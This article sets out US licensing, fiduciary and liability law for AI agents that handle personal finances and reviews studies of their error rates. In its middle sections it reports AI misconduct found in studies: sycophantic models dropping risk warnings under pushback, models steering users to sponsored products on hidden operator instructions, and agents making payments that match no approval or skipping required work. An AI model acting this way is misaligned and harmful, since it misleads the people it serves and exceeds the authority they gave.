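# Licensing, fiduciary duty and liability when AI agents handle personal finances

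## What do AI agents do with people's money, and who stands behind them?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out steps for a user. In personal finance, those steps range from sorting last month's card payments to selling someone's shares. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can now do both. Congress, the states and the financial regulators wrote most US rules on handling other people's money with licensed individuals and registered firms in mind, long before chatbots could read bank accounts. As a result, it is often unclear which rules apply to the software and which company is responsible for it.

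In May 2026 more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial goals, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Should you trust AI to manage your money?*, cites Vlad Golyk, coauthor of a McKinsey report on wealth management, for the estimate that more than a third of consumers use such tools for guidance on their investments. Neither figure measures how many people act on the answers.

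### Informing, recommending and acting

A tool can handle someone's finances at three levels: informing, recommending and acting. It informs when it reports or explains facts, such as what a user spent on groceries or what a bond is. It recommends when it tells a particular user what to do, and it acts when it changes something, for instance by placing an order or paying a bill. No statute uses these levels, and the legal thresholds differ for securities, payments and taxes. The levels are still a fair guide to risk, because a user has fewer chances to catch a mistake as a tool moves from informing to acting.

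ChatGPT's finance feature informs users and makes recommendations. OpenAI launched it on 15 May 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan, which then cost $100 a month according to Quartz, and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank and investment accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts.

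At launch, OpenAI published two sample answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave tips that would suit almost anyone, such as canceling duplicate subscriptions, waiting 48 hours before an impulse purchase, and setting up an automatic transfer on payday. With linked accounts, it used the user's $110,000 salary and spending since 1 February to cap dining at $450 a month and shopping at $300, and told the user to move $500 a month into savings automatically. This second answer combines information (a table of the user's spending) with recommendations (the caps and the transfer) without marking which is which.

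The sample also contains an error that a hurried user would probably miss. It lists about $1,620 of dining between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. A $450 cap would save about $50 a month, but the answer projects savings of $150 to $250. The projected savings on shopping and transport are also too high. Based on the listed spending, the whole plan would free about $230 to $370 a month, well short of the recommended $500 transfer to savings. For a household with a low balance, transferring the full $500 could cause an overdraft. ChatGPT could not make the transfer, so the user would have to set it up at the bank and could check the figures first.

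The feature has expanded since May but still cannot make changes to a user's accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, US users on the free plan can now use it too. Users can also link a credit report from the credit bureau Experian and run a "Tax Checkup", which estimates their refund or tax bill for 2026 but does not prepare a return. According to the same page, the feature cannot move money, pay bills, trade, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes, and OpenAI disclaims any role as a fiduciary, investment adviser, broker or tax preparer.

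Other parts of ChatGPT can act, however. Plugins, which connect ChatGPT to another company's service, can now submit trades. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user reviews each proposed trade in a confirmation step that the financial provider controls, and the provider then executes it. A permission saved earlier does not count as standing permission to trade. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that also offers US stocks and futures, announced such a plugin on 17 November 2026.

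Four days earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents make purchases. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays without access to the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The wallet is available first to US Pro subscribers, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

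Some brokers and exchanges already let AI agents trade without the customer approving each order. Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin requires approval for every order, but the company also offers a separate connection through which an agent can trade without it (EconoTimes, *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin*, 2026). *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) describes a similar service at a large online broker, where a customer gives instructions in ordinary language and a connected AI platform watches the market, compares opportunities with those instructions and submits orders.

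Coinbase lets customers limit the value of an agent's trades, both per order and per rolling 24 hours. It enforces these limits on its own servers, where neither the agent nor a prompt can change them, but trades are uncapped unless the customer sets a limit. An agent can lose a customer's money in bad trades, but no Coinbase tool lets it withdraw cash or cryptocurrency, apart from payments of up to about $5 each to approved data providers.

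### The parties in the chain

A transaction made through an AI agent usually involves four parties besides the user. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer offers it to consumers as a product. A data connector passes account information to the product with the user's permission. A bank or broker holds the money and carries out instructions.

One company often fills more than one of these roles. In ChatGPT's finance feature, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and Plaid is the connector. Plaid says the customer decides what to share and which apps can see it. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers of Robinhood, a brokerage app, can use trading agents built on a model from either OpenAI or Anthropic. In this case the broker is also the deployer, and the developer is an outside supplier. With Coinbase's separate connection,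 the customer chooses the AI product and links it to the exchange. A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet involves no data connector, but it adds a shop, a card network and the bank that issued the card.

An error can enter at any of these points. A bank may supply balances without a full transaction history, and OpenAI warns that a spending summary can be wrong if it counts transfers between a user's own accounts as spending. When Coinbase tested its connection, weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The company also found that Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Whether a customer can review an order before it is placed may therefore depend on the company that supplies the AI model rather than the one that executes the trade.

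Coinbase places the risk on the customer, who it says is "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising any trade. That statement is evidence of how Coinbase wants the contract to be read. Whether a court or regulator would agree depends on duties that the company may not be able to disclaim by contract.

### Licence, fiduciary duty, negligence and discretion

A licence is official permission to carry on an activity. For firms, it is often a registration with a regulator. Someone who needs a licence and lacks one breaks the law by doing the work, even if the work is excellent and the customer makes money. Lawyers use the term "regulatory perimeter" for the line between activities that need a licence and those that do not.

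A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. Most sellers do not have this duty, so a shop may promote the toaster with the higher margin. Investment advisers do have it, so an adviser who earns more from one fund than from another must disclose the conflict and still serve the client's interest.

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty of care. The person harmed has to prove the duty, the breach, a loss, and that the breach caused the loss. The defendant doesn't need to hold a licence or have a relationship of special trust with that person, so in principle a claim can reach a software company that has never registered with a financial regulator. The duty is often hard to prove, because US courts are slower to find one when the only harm is lost money than when someone has suffered an injury or damage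 to property.

Discretion is authority to act on someone's account without asking before each transaction. A firm that chooses trades for a customer generally owes that customer more than a firm that only takes orders. Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin leaves the final choice with the customer, while a separate Coinbase connection lets an agent choose within limits the customer has set. Because the customer brings the agent, it is unclear whether some firm holds discretion over the account or the customer is exercising their own discretion through a tool.

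### Why software is not an agent in law

The word "agent" is confusing here because it also has a legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control, such as a broker who buys shares on a customer's instructions. The agent owes the principal fiduciary duties, and the principal can sue if the agent breaks them.

Software cannot fill that role. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the main reference on the point, is a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not binding, though courts often follow it. It limits agency to persons, meaning individuals, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties. Its commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a malfunction that neither the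 designer nor the user foresaw has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool. The rule exists because a program cannot consent to a duty, owns nothing and cannot pay damages. If the law treated it as a separate agent, a firm could blame a wrongdoer that nobody can usefully sue.

Legislatures have put much the same idea into statute for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with another program or with a human being, even if no individual knew of or reviewed the program's actions or the resulting terms. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", meaning an automated tool, not an agent in the legal sense. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and a person's acts include those of their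 own software, according to the drafters' comments. If someone tells an AI agent to buy two concert tickets and it buys them for the wrong night, the buyer normally cannot escape the contract just by pointing out that they never saw the order.

The act covers ordinary contracts and sales of goods but leaves most of the law on bank funds transfers and investment securities to other statutes. Its drafters had programs with fixed instructions in mind. They acknowledged in their comments that artificial intelligence might one day allow software to operate autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

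Attribution binds the ticket buyer to the seller, just as it binds a firm to the dealings of its own customer-service software, but it does not settle whether the buyer can recover the loss from the deployer or the developer. The company that runs the software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. If the company has agreed to act for a customer, it is the agent and the software is its tool. Much of the dispute over consumer AI agents is about whether the customer is using a tool or a firm is performing a service for the customer.

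### Which law governs which task

US financial law has different rules for different activities, so a single conversation can fall under several statutes. A user might ask where the month's money went, whether to sell a fund, and how the sale would affect their tax bill. The table lists the main federal rules for five common tasks, and includes state law where it matters most.

| Task | Usual level of involvement | Main body of US law |
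|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | Informing and recommending | No general licence; federal and state bans on unfair and deceptive practices; state licensing for some debt services |
| Investment advice | Recommending | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and state adviser laws |
| Trading | Acting | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator; Commodity Exchange Act for futures |
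| Payments | Acting | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E for bank accounts and debit cards; Truth in Lending Act for credit cards |
| Tax returns | Recommending and acting | Internal Revenue Code rules on paid tax return preparers; Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for professionals who practise before the tax authority, the IRS |

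## How often do AI tools get money questions wrong?

No single error rate covers budgeting, investing, payments and taxes. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the model, the task and what the testers counted as an error.

More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI build a benchmark (a set of scored test tasks) for ChatGPT's finance feature and grade the answers. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines the experts' grades for quality with a measure of accuracy, but OpenAI's announcement did not give the weights, the number of tasks or the share of answers with a serious error. A score of 79 could therefore mean that most answers left out a minor point, or that one answer in five would have cost the user thousands of dollars.

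An AI tool's overall score can be much higher than the share of its answers that are fully correct. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests corporate tax research with 193 questions written by tax professionals, who also wrote a checklist for each answer. In September 2026 the best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64% with partial credit, but only 49.22% of its answers passed every check. Some of the missed checks were minor. Corporate tax is also harder than most household questions, so the gap may be smaller for personal finance.

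Errors by AI tools on money questions fall into six kinds: wrong facts, wrong arithmetic, missing personal details, unsuitable risk, steering towards sponsored products, and actions beyond the user's instructions. Users need to know which kind to expect because errors differ in how much they cost and how easy they are to catch.

### Wrong facts

In 2026 the UK consumer group Which? put 15 common money questions to five free tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy. Gemini did best with 67% of the marks, while ChatGPT and Perplexity each got 58%. ChatGPT named a savings product that did not exist. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

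The sample of 15 questions is small, and Google objected that it was too small to be representative. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different answers in its own test with web search on. The percentages are shares of the available marks, so a score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

AI tools sometimes miss a mistake in the user's question. In a test published in November 2025, Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a UK tax-free savings or investment account. The allowance is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed the error. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, a user who followed ChatGPT's advice could have broken the tax authority's rules. The allowance is easy to look up, but a user who believes the wrong figure has no reason to check it.

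### Wrong arithmetic

Tax returns are a good test of arithmetic because each line has a correct value. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models all the information needed to calculate 51 fairly simple US federal returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32% of the returns. Its score rose to 52% when each line could be off by up to $5.

Many of the errors were tiny. In one case, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets to an income of $26,000 and got a tax of $2,789. The IRS requires people with taxable incomes below $100,000 to use a lookup table, which gives $2,792. Other errors affected more than one calculation. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty-line figure to work out a health insurance credit, which also made the main return wrong.

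Newer models do not do much better on their own. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran the benchmark in its version for the 2025 tax year and published the results in October 2026. They counted a return as right only if every line matched:

| Model | Unaided | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

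Scores rose sharply when the models wrote a tax program instead of doing the sums themselves. Each model turned the IRS forms and instructions into code, ran the code on sample returns and corrected the mistakes. GPT-6's program then got 100% of the test returns right, and the best scores for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were 95% and 92.5%. But on returns for 2024, one version of the method lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86.3%. The results suggest that a tool's accuracy on taxes depends heavily on how the deployer builds it. Ordinary tax software already calculates with fixed code, and a deployer can connect a chatbot to it.

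### Missing personal details

TaxCalcBench gives the model every relevant fact. Real taxpayers often don't know which facts matter, so a tool has to ask.

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test by the personal finance site NerdWallet for the 2026 tax season. Three testers each put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity. The tools got nearly full marks on three questions from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals. They did worse on four open-ended questions from fictional taxpayers. Several answers named the wrong state for the user to file in, and some were based on the user filing a single return, without mentioning other options. One answer incorrectly listed none of a user's $10,000 in overtime pay as deductible.

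The New York Times reported in March 2026 that it had given eight fictional tax situations to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Their answers for the refund or tax owed were off by more than $2,000 on average, according to the version The Star republished as *A word to the wise* (2026). The most advanced models did better when the reporters first sorted every item by the IRS document it belonged to, which few taxpayers would know how to do.

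DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, has since tested directly whether AI agents ask for the facts they need. For its *TaxLab*, a certified accountant and an AI model created 55 fictional taxpayers with returns for 2025. The agent started with only some of the facts and had to get the rest from a simulated taxpayer, who revealed them only in reply to a specific question. Of nine models current in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key field right, in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final result, in 81.8% of cases, which still left almost one return in five with a wrong result.

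These errors are harder to catch than a wrong tax rate, because a return can look complete and add up correctly while omitting a credit that the tool's questions didn't cover.

### Unsuitable risk

Investment advice has no answer key, because reasonable advisers disagree about how much of someone's savings should be in stocks. Researchers can still compare a tool's advice with standard economic theory, or check whether it takes the client's whole situation into account.

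AI financial advice compares fairly well with what theory recommends. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts about their own finances, then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. In the simulation, almost all of them had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many people in the survey had saved little. Nearly all owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced the share they held in stocks after age 45. The results were similar with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

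The advice led people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also put more of men's money than women's into stock funds. About two-thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest remained when the prompts differed only in the stated gender.

Other studies found that models rely too much on a client's answer to one question. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 fictional clients and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to choose investments for them. For most of the models, the portfolio depended mainly on how much risk the client said they would take, and income hardly mattered. The full-size GPT-5.4 took more of the client's situation into account. A client who likes risk may still need the money for a house deposit next year, which would make a portfolio full of stocks unsuitable.

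People's answers to questions about risk also change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The paper tested how seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, advised 800 of these households when only that answer differed. Where a household's answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For someone with $100,000 in savings, a 30-point change would move $30,000 into or out of stocks.

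Some people probably changed their minds for good reasons, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. The study did not measure losses, and a human adviser who relied on a single answer would have the same problem. Asking one clarifying question helped in a scripted test. When the client corrected the earlier answer, the average change fell from 33.5 points to 1.9.

A model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call "sycophancy," can make unsuitable risk worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The model raises concerns, but after the user pushes back once, it drops the warning and suggests lenders.

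*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in eight models, using questions about companies' financial filings. When the researchers added a user profile with preferences that pointed towards a wrong answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one test fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge the profile's influence in 76% of its wrong answers. The result matters for personal finance because ChatGPT can save a user's goals and priorities and use them in later answers. But the researchers wrote the profiles to mislead, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested in April 2026.

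*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model flattered people, yet on average they made more accurate choices after consulting it. They also became more confident, which would be a drawback whenever the advice was wrong.

### Steering towards sponsored products

A tool can also give bad advice because someone has paid for the recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently encouraged 23 models to favour sponsored flights. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In a May 2026 follow-up, users could largely prevent this by adding a short request, such as asking for a comparison table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI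 models.

The experiment shows that models will often follow such instructions. It is not evidence that any company gives them, though companies have a growing commercial reason to do so. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets in August. When Which? asked Copilot how to sell a home quickly, the answer included a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than the market price. Users can recognise a labelled advertisement, but it is much harder for them to notice that an operator's hidden instructions have changed the recommendation itself.

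### Actions beyond the instruction

When an agent can make payments, a mistake may cost money before the user sees it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (November 2026) tested 12 AI setups on 80 payment tasks each. Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed, or about 18%. The most common failure was paying twice, which happened in 55 attempts.

The best models did far better than that average. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no money errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed every task that tested whether it could keep to a budget, but only 27% of those designed to trick it. A customer who sees an agent handle routine purchases well may therefore learn little about how it would deal with a dishonest seller.

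Agents can also pay without permission. *Bank-World* (October 2026) covers 1,600 attempts at 50 banking tasks. Some agents made payments that did not match any approval. Others reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work, an error that a test of final answers alone would miss.

### From error rates to losses

Eighty tasks are too few to show that a tool is safe for millions of people. An agent that made a money error in 1% of tasks would still have about a 45% chance of completing 80 tasks without one.

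At the scale on which people use these tools, an error rate of 1% can cause many losses. Suppose that one in ten of the 200 million people who bring money questions to ChatGPT each month acts on one answer a month, and that 1% of those answers contain an error that costs $100. The result would be:

200 million × 10% × 1% = 200,000 losses a month, or $20 million in total.

Only the number of users comes from OpenAI. The other figures are assumptions, and the true values could be much higher or lower. An Adobe poll cited in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* found that 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

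The calculation also leaves out the money that good answers save and the mistakes people would have made without the tool. AI advice could cause 200,000 losses a month and still leave users better off on average.

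## When must an AI tool register as an investment adviser?

A company generally has to register as an investment adviser if it meets the definition in section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The definition covers any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Because the definition is based on the activity, using software to give the advice does not exempt a company. No court is known to have applied the definition to a general-purpose chatbot.

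The Act's fiduciary duty and its ban on fraud apply to everyone who meets the definition of "investment adviser", registered or not. A deployer that wrongly believes it is outside the definition would still be bound by both, and would also be breaking the law by operating without registration.

### Compensation, business and securities

The main guidance on the three elements is a 1987 release by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), written with financial planners in mind. It does not bind courts, but the industry has relied on it for almost four decades.

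The staff interpreted compensation broadly to mean any economic benefit, including a fee for a bundle of services with no separate price for the advice. Commissions count too, so the money can come from someone other than the person who gets the advice. A ChatGPT subscription would probably qualify because it pays for the finance feature along with everything else. The free plan is a harder case. Advertising revenue is an economic benefit, but a deployer could argue that it earns this revenue from users' attention and would earn the same amount whatever they asked about.

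SEC staff consider a person "in the business" if they present themselves as an adviser, receive a clearly definable charge for advice or a payment when the client acts on it, or give specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. Advice need not be their main activity. OpenAI disclaims the role of adviser and does not charge separately for advice, which leaves the third test. Nobody has published how often ChatGPT gives users advice about particular securities, but OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that it does so only on "rare and isolated" occasions. It could reply that it sells general software and that users bring up the securities themselves. That reply is more persuasive for a bare chatbot than for a feature that invites people to link their brokerage accounts.

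Securities include shares, bonds and funds. Ordinary bank deposits and most insurance policies are not securities, and whether a cryptocurrency is one depends on the token and how it is sold. SEC staff interpret "advice" to include recommendations about individual stocks or a category of securities, such as technology shares, and comparisons between securities and other investments.

Banks are excluded even if they meet all three elements, as are accountants and lawyers whose advice is only incidental to their profession. Brokers have a similar exclusion if they receive no special payment for advice. An AI company is usually none of these, so it would try to use the exclusion for publishers.

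### Can a chatbot be a publisher?

The Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of "general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's funds. He kept selling investment newsletters to subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him, but the Court ruled in his favor without a dissent.

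The majority treated the newsletters as bona fide because they contained disinterested commentary rather than promotion by someone with a stake in the shares. They had general and regular circulation because Lowe offered them to the public and did not time them to particular market events. The Court also presumed that the exclusion applied as long as communications between writer and reader stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the kind of relationship an adviser has with a client.

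When a user links a brokerage account to a chatbot and asks whether to keep a fund that makes up half of their savings, the deployer can still argue that the chatbot's answer is impersonal. The deployer runs the same model for everyone, and none of its employees considers this user's affairs. The user supplies the facts, much as they would to an online retirement calculator. The Court in *Lowe* was also worried about "person-to-person" relationships, which seem to need a person at each end.

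In *Lowe*, though, readers worked out for themselves what the newsletter meant for their portfolios, whereas here the software does that work and gives the answer to one person. The point about employees would also exclude robo-advisers, which run the same code for all their clients, yet the SEC has long regulated them under the Act. The company that offers the service is a legal person even if nobody there reads the conversation. On balance, the exclusion seems a poor fit for answers drawn from someone's own accounts.

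It fits better when a chatbot has no linked accounts or saved profile and explains what a bond fund is to anyone who asks. Even then, the conversation can become personal by the second message, if the user types in their age, salary and holdings.

A tool could also fail the other two conditions. A deployer that took money to favour certain funds would struggle to call its commentary disinterested. A tool that sends an alert when the market falls is timing its advice to market events. The defendant in *SEC v. Park* (2000), known as "Tokyo Joe", ran an early online service that sold stock picks through a website, emails and a chat room. The SEC alleged that he was selling shares he had told members to buy. He argued that the case should be dismissed because he was a publisher, but a federal court in Chicago refused.

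A deployer could also argue that a registration requirement for chatbots violates the First Amendment because it licenses speech. In *Lowe*, three justices thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters. Justice White, writing for them, would have allowed licensing where someone takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client. The majority did not decide the constitutional question. The deployer could cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in pregnancy clinics, in which the Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. It is unclear whether the argument would succeed, but White's test would allow licensing of a tool that advises one person on one portfolio.

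### The trading software in *Vartuli*

The closest older case on software, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), arose under a different statute. AVCO Financial sold a program named Recurrence that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures from market prices. AVCO advertised large profits and told customers to follow every signal. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, sued for fraud and failure to register. A federal appeals court held that AVCO was a commodity trading advisor, the futures equivalent of an investment adviser.

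So a company can be an adviser because of a program it sells, even if none of its staff discuss trades with the customer. The court also rejected AVCO's argument that free speech protected it from having to register. AVCO had told customers to obey the signals without using their own judgment, and the court compared such signals to a command that starts or stops a machine.

That reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a fund gets reasons, can argue with them and then decides, so the answer is much more like ordinary speech than a Recurrence signal was. An agent that trades within preset limits is more comparable to Recurrence, because there may be no human decision between the output and the order.

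The statutes also differ, because the futures law protects publishers only if their trading advice is incidental to their business, and the Advisers Act puts no such condition on its publisher exclusion. A seller of impersonal stock signals could therefore have a defence that AVCO lacked. AVCO also sold one program for one purpose, while a language model has thousands of uses and may reach the customer through another company's product.

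The CFTC narrowed its registration requirement in the same year. Its rule now exempts trading advisors that neither direct client accounts nor tailor advice to a client's positions or circumstances. Both statutes therefore make it much harder for a company to stay unregistered if it tailors its advice to the individual.

### Three prompts

A deployer can answer "Where did my money go last month, and how much should I save?" without giving advice about securities. OpenAI's sample savings plan would not make OpenAI an investment adviser, even if the arithmetic were wrong. But a tool that recommends putting the savings in a money market fund has begun to give investment advice, because the fund is a security. A money market deposit account is a bank deposit, and the user may not notice any difference between the two names.

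**"Are index funds better than picking shares?"** Index funds are securities, and the SEC staff treats a comparison between categories of securities as advice. But a general answer about costs and diversification can reasonably be called education or impersonal commentary. That description could be challenged, because the tool writes the answer on demand for one reader, unlike an ordinary publication. Even so, the SEC would probably not bring a case over an explanation that is common in books on investing. If the user adds "given what I already own", and the tool reads the account and recommends a particular fund, the case for registration becomes strong.

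When a user tells an AI tool to "sell my shares and buy this," the instruction, taken literally, is an order. The user has chosen what to sell and what to buy, so a tool that passes the order on gives no advice, and the relevant law is broker law. But real instructions have gaps. If the user owns six stocks and asks the tool to sell enough to buy a certain fund, the user hasn't specified which stock to sell. A tool that proposes one is recommending a sale.

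If a company's agent chooses and makes trades for a customer without recommending them first, the company cannot safely argue that it gave no advice. In *Abrahamson v. Fleschner* (1977), a federal appeals court held that managers who controlled their investors' money were investment advisers, since they advised by deciding what to buy and sell. The law is less clear when the customer configured the agent.

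### State registration, the SEC and the internet adviser exemption

Congress divided the supervision of advisers in 1996, so larger firms register with the SEC and most smaller ones register with the states where they do business. Size is usually measured by assets under management. A firm can generally register with the SEC at $100 million and must do so at $110 million, with some exceptions, such as a lower threshold for firms based in New York.

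Assets under management is a poor measure for AI tools because it includes only accounts that a firm supervises continuously and regularly. If a tool answers questions but leaves trading to the user, its operator may not supervise any accounts. The operator would then have no assets under management, even with ten million customers. Unless it qualified for federal registration on another basis, it might have to register separately in many states.

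The internet adviser exemption lets online firms register with the SEC when they would otherwise be too small to do so. Despite its name, it does not excuse them from registration. SEC registration replaces state registration, although states can still charge fees, require notice filings and prosecute fraud.

The SEC created the exemption in 2002 and tightened it in March 2024, after its examiners had found many firms using it that did not qualify. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply. An internet adviser must now:

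- give all its advice through an interactive website, app or similar platform, which has to be working at all times apart from brief outages;
- serve more than one client through it on an ongoing basis;
- generate the advice with software, from personal information that each client supplies.

The old rule let an internet adviser advise up to 14 clients a year in other ways. The SEC removed that exception, so an internet adviser can no longer have a human planner advise its wealthier customers.

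The exemption's wording about software readily covers language models. But relying on the exemption is a problem for a company that would rather be treated as a publisher, because it is only for firms whose advice is based on each client's personal information. A company that uses it has more or less conceded that its advice is personal.

### Developer, deployer or platform

The Act applies to a "person", which means an individual or a company. A model is neither, so it cannot register, and the practical dispute is over which company must register.

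The deployer is the most natural candidate for registration. It offers the service under its own name, writes the instructions that the model follows, decides whether to connect bank accounts and collects the subscription fee. It can also restrict the model to general explanations if it does not want to be an adviser. The main objection is that a broad definition would cover companies that nobody regards as advisers, such as the makers of search engines and spreadsheets, whose products also help people choose investments. Limiting the rule to deployers whose product recommends particular securities to a particular user could meet much of that objection.

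A developer that supplies a model to a brokerage app is paid for computing and may never know that the app's customer exists. Its position looks similar to that of a company that sells research software to a human adviser. Yet the developer's choices affect the advice. In the study by Bakshi and colleagues, some models reacted more strongly than others to a changed answer about risk. A deployer can test for such differences but usually cannot retrain the model. The developer's responsibility for the quality of its model is a reason for product or contract claims against it, but does not obviously make it an adviser. A company that is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT's finance feature, gets no protection from this distinction.

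The third candidate is the platform that holds the account. A broker that only executes an order from an outside agent has not recommended the trade. That argument is weaker if the broker selects the agent, promotes it or earns more when customers follow the agent's suggestions. If a Coinbase customer connects an outside chatbot, for example, Coinbase can say that it only received an order, and the chatbot company can say that it only supplied a general tool, though the customer may have believed that one of them was advising.

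Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins to ask for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice through AI agents. They were concerned, among other things, about the accountability of AI developers, whom the Act does not address by name.

### What the SEC has said

Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has publicly raised the same questions without answering them, first in a speech on 2 December 2025, *Remarks To The American Bar Association’s Federal Regulation Of Securities Committee* (Daly, 2025). He described an adviser's own AI agent that would answer investors' questions about hundreds of pages of fund documents. He asked whether its output would be marketing material or investment advice, when the agent itself would need to be registered,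 and who would be liable for bad advice: "the adviser, the developer, or a third-party platform".

Daly returned to the subject on 3 February 2026 in a speech to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) lists much the same open issues, including registration and responsibility for errors. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that Daly said liability concerns were slowing the industry's use of AI but should not be insurmountable. He also invited firms to propose pilot programmes and to request no-action letters, in which SEC staff state that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described.

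Daly's example in both speeches was an agent that helps investors understand fund documents. If a registered adviser offers such an agent, the SEC already supervises the company behind it, and the open question is whether the agent changes anything. The example does not address the more basic problem of a chatbot from a company that has never registered. The speeches also do not bind anyone. Daly opened the December one with the standard notice that his remarks did not necessarily reflect the views of the Commission or its other staff.

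In the autumn he gave more practical advice, telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That advice is more useful to a registered firm, whose existing duties cover the AI tools it already uses, than to a company that wants to know whether it must register.

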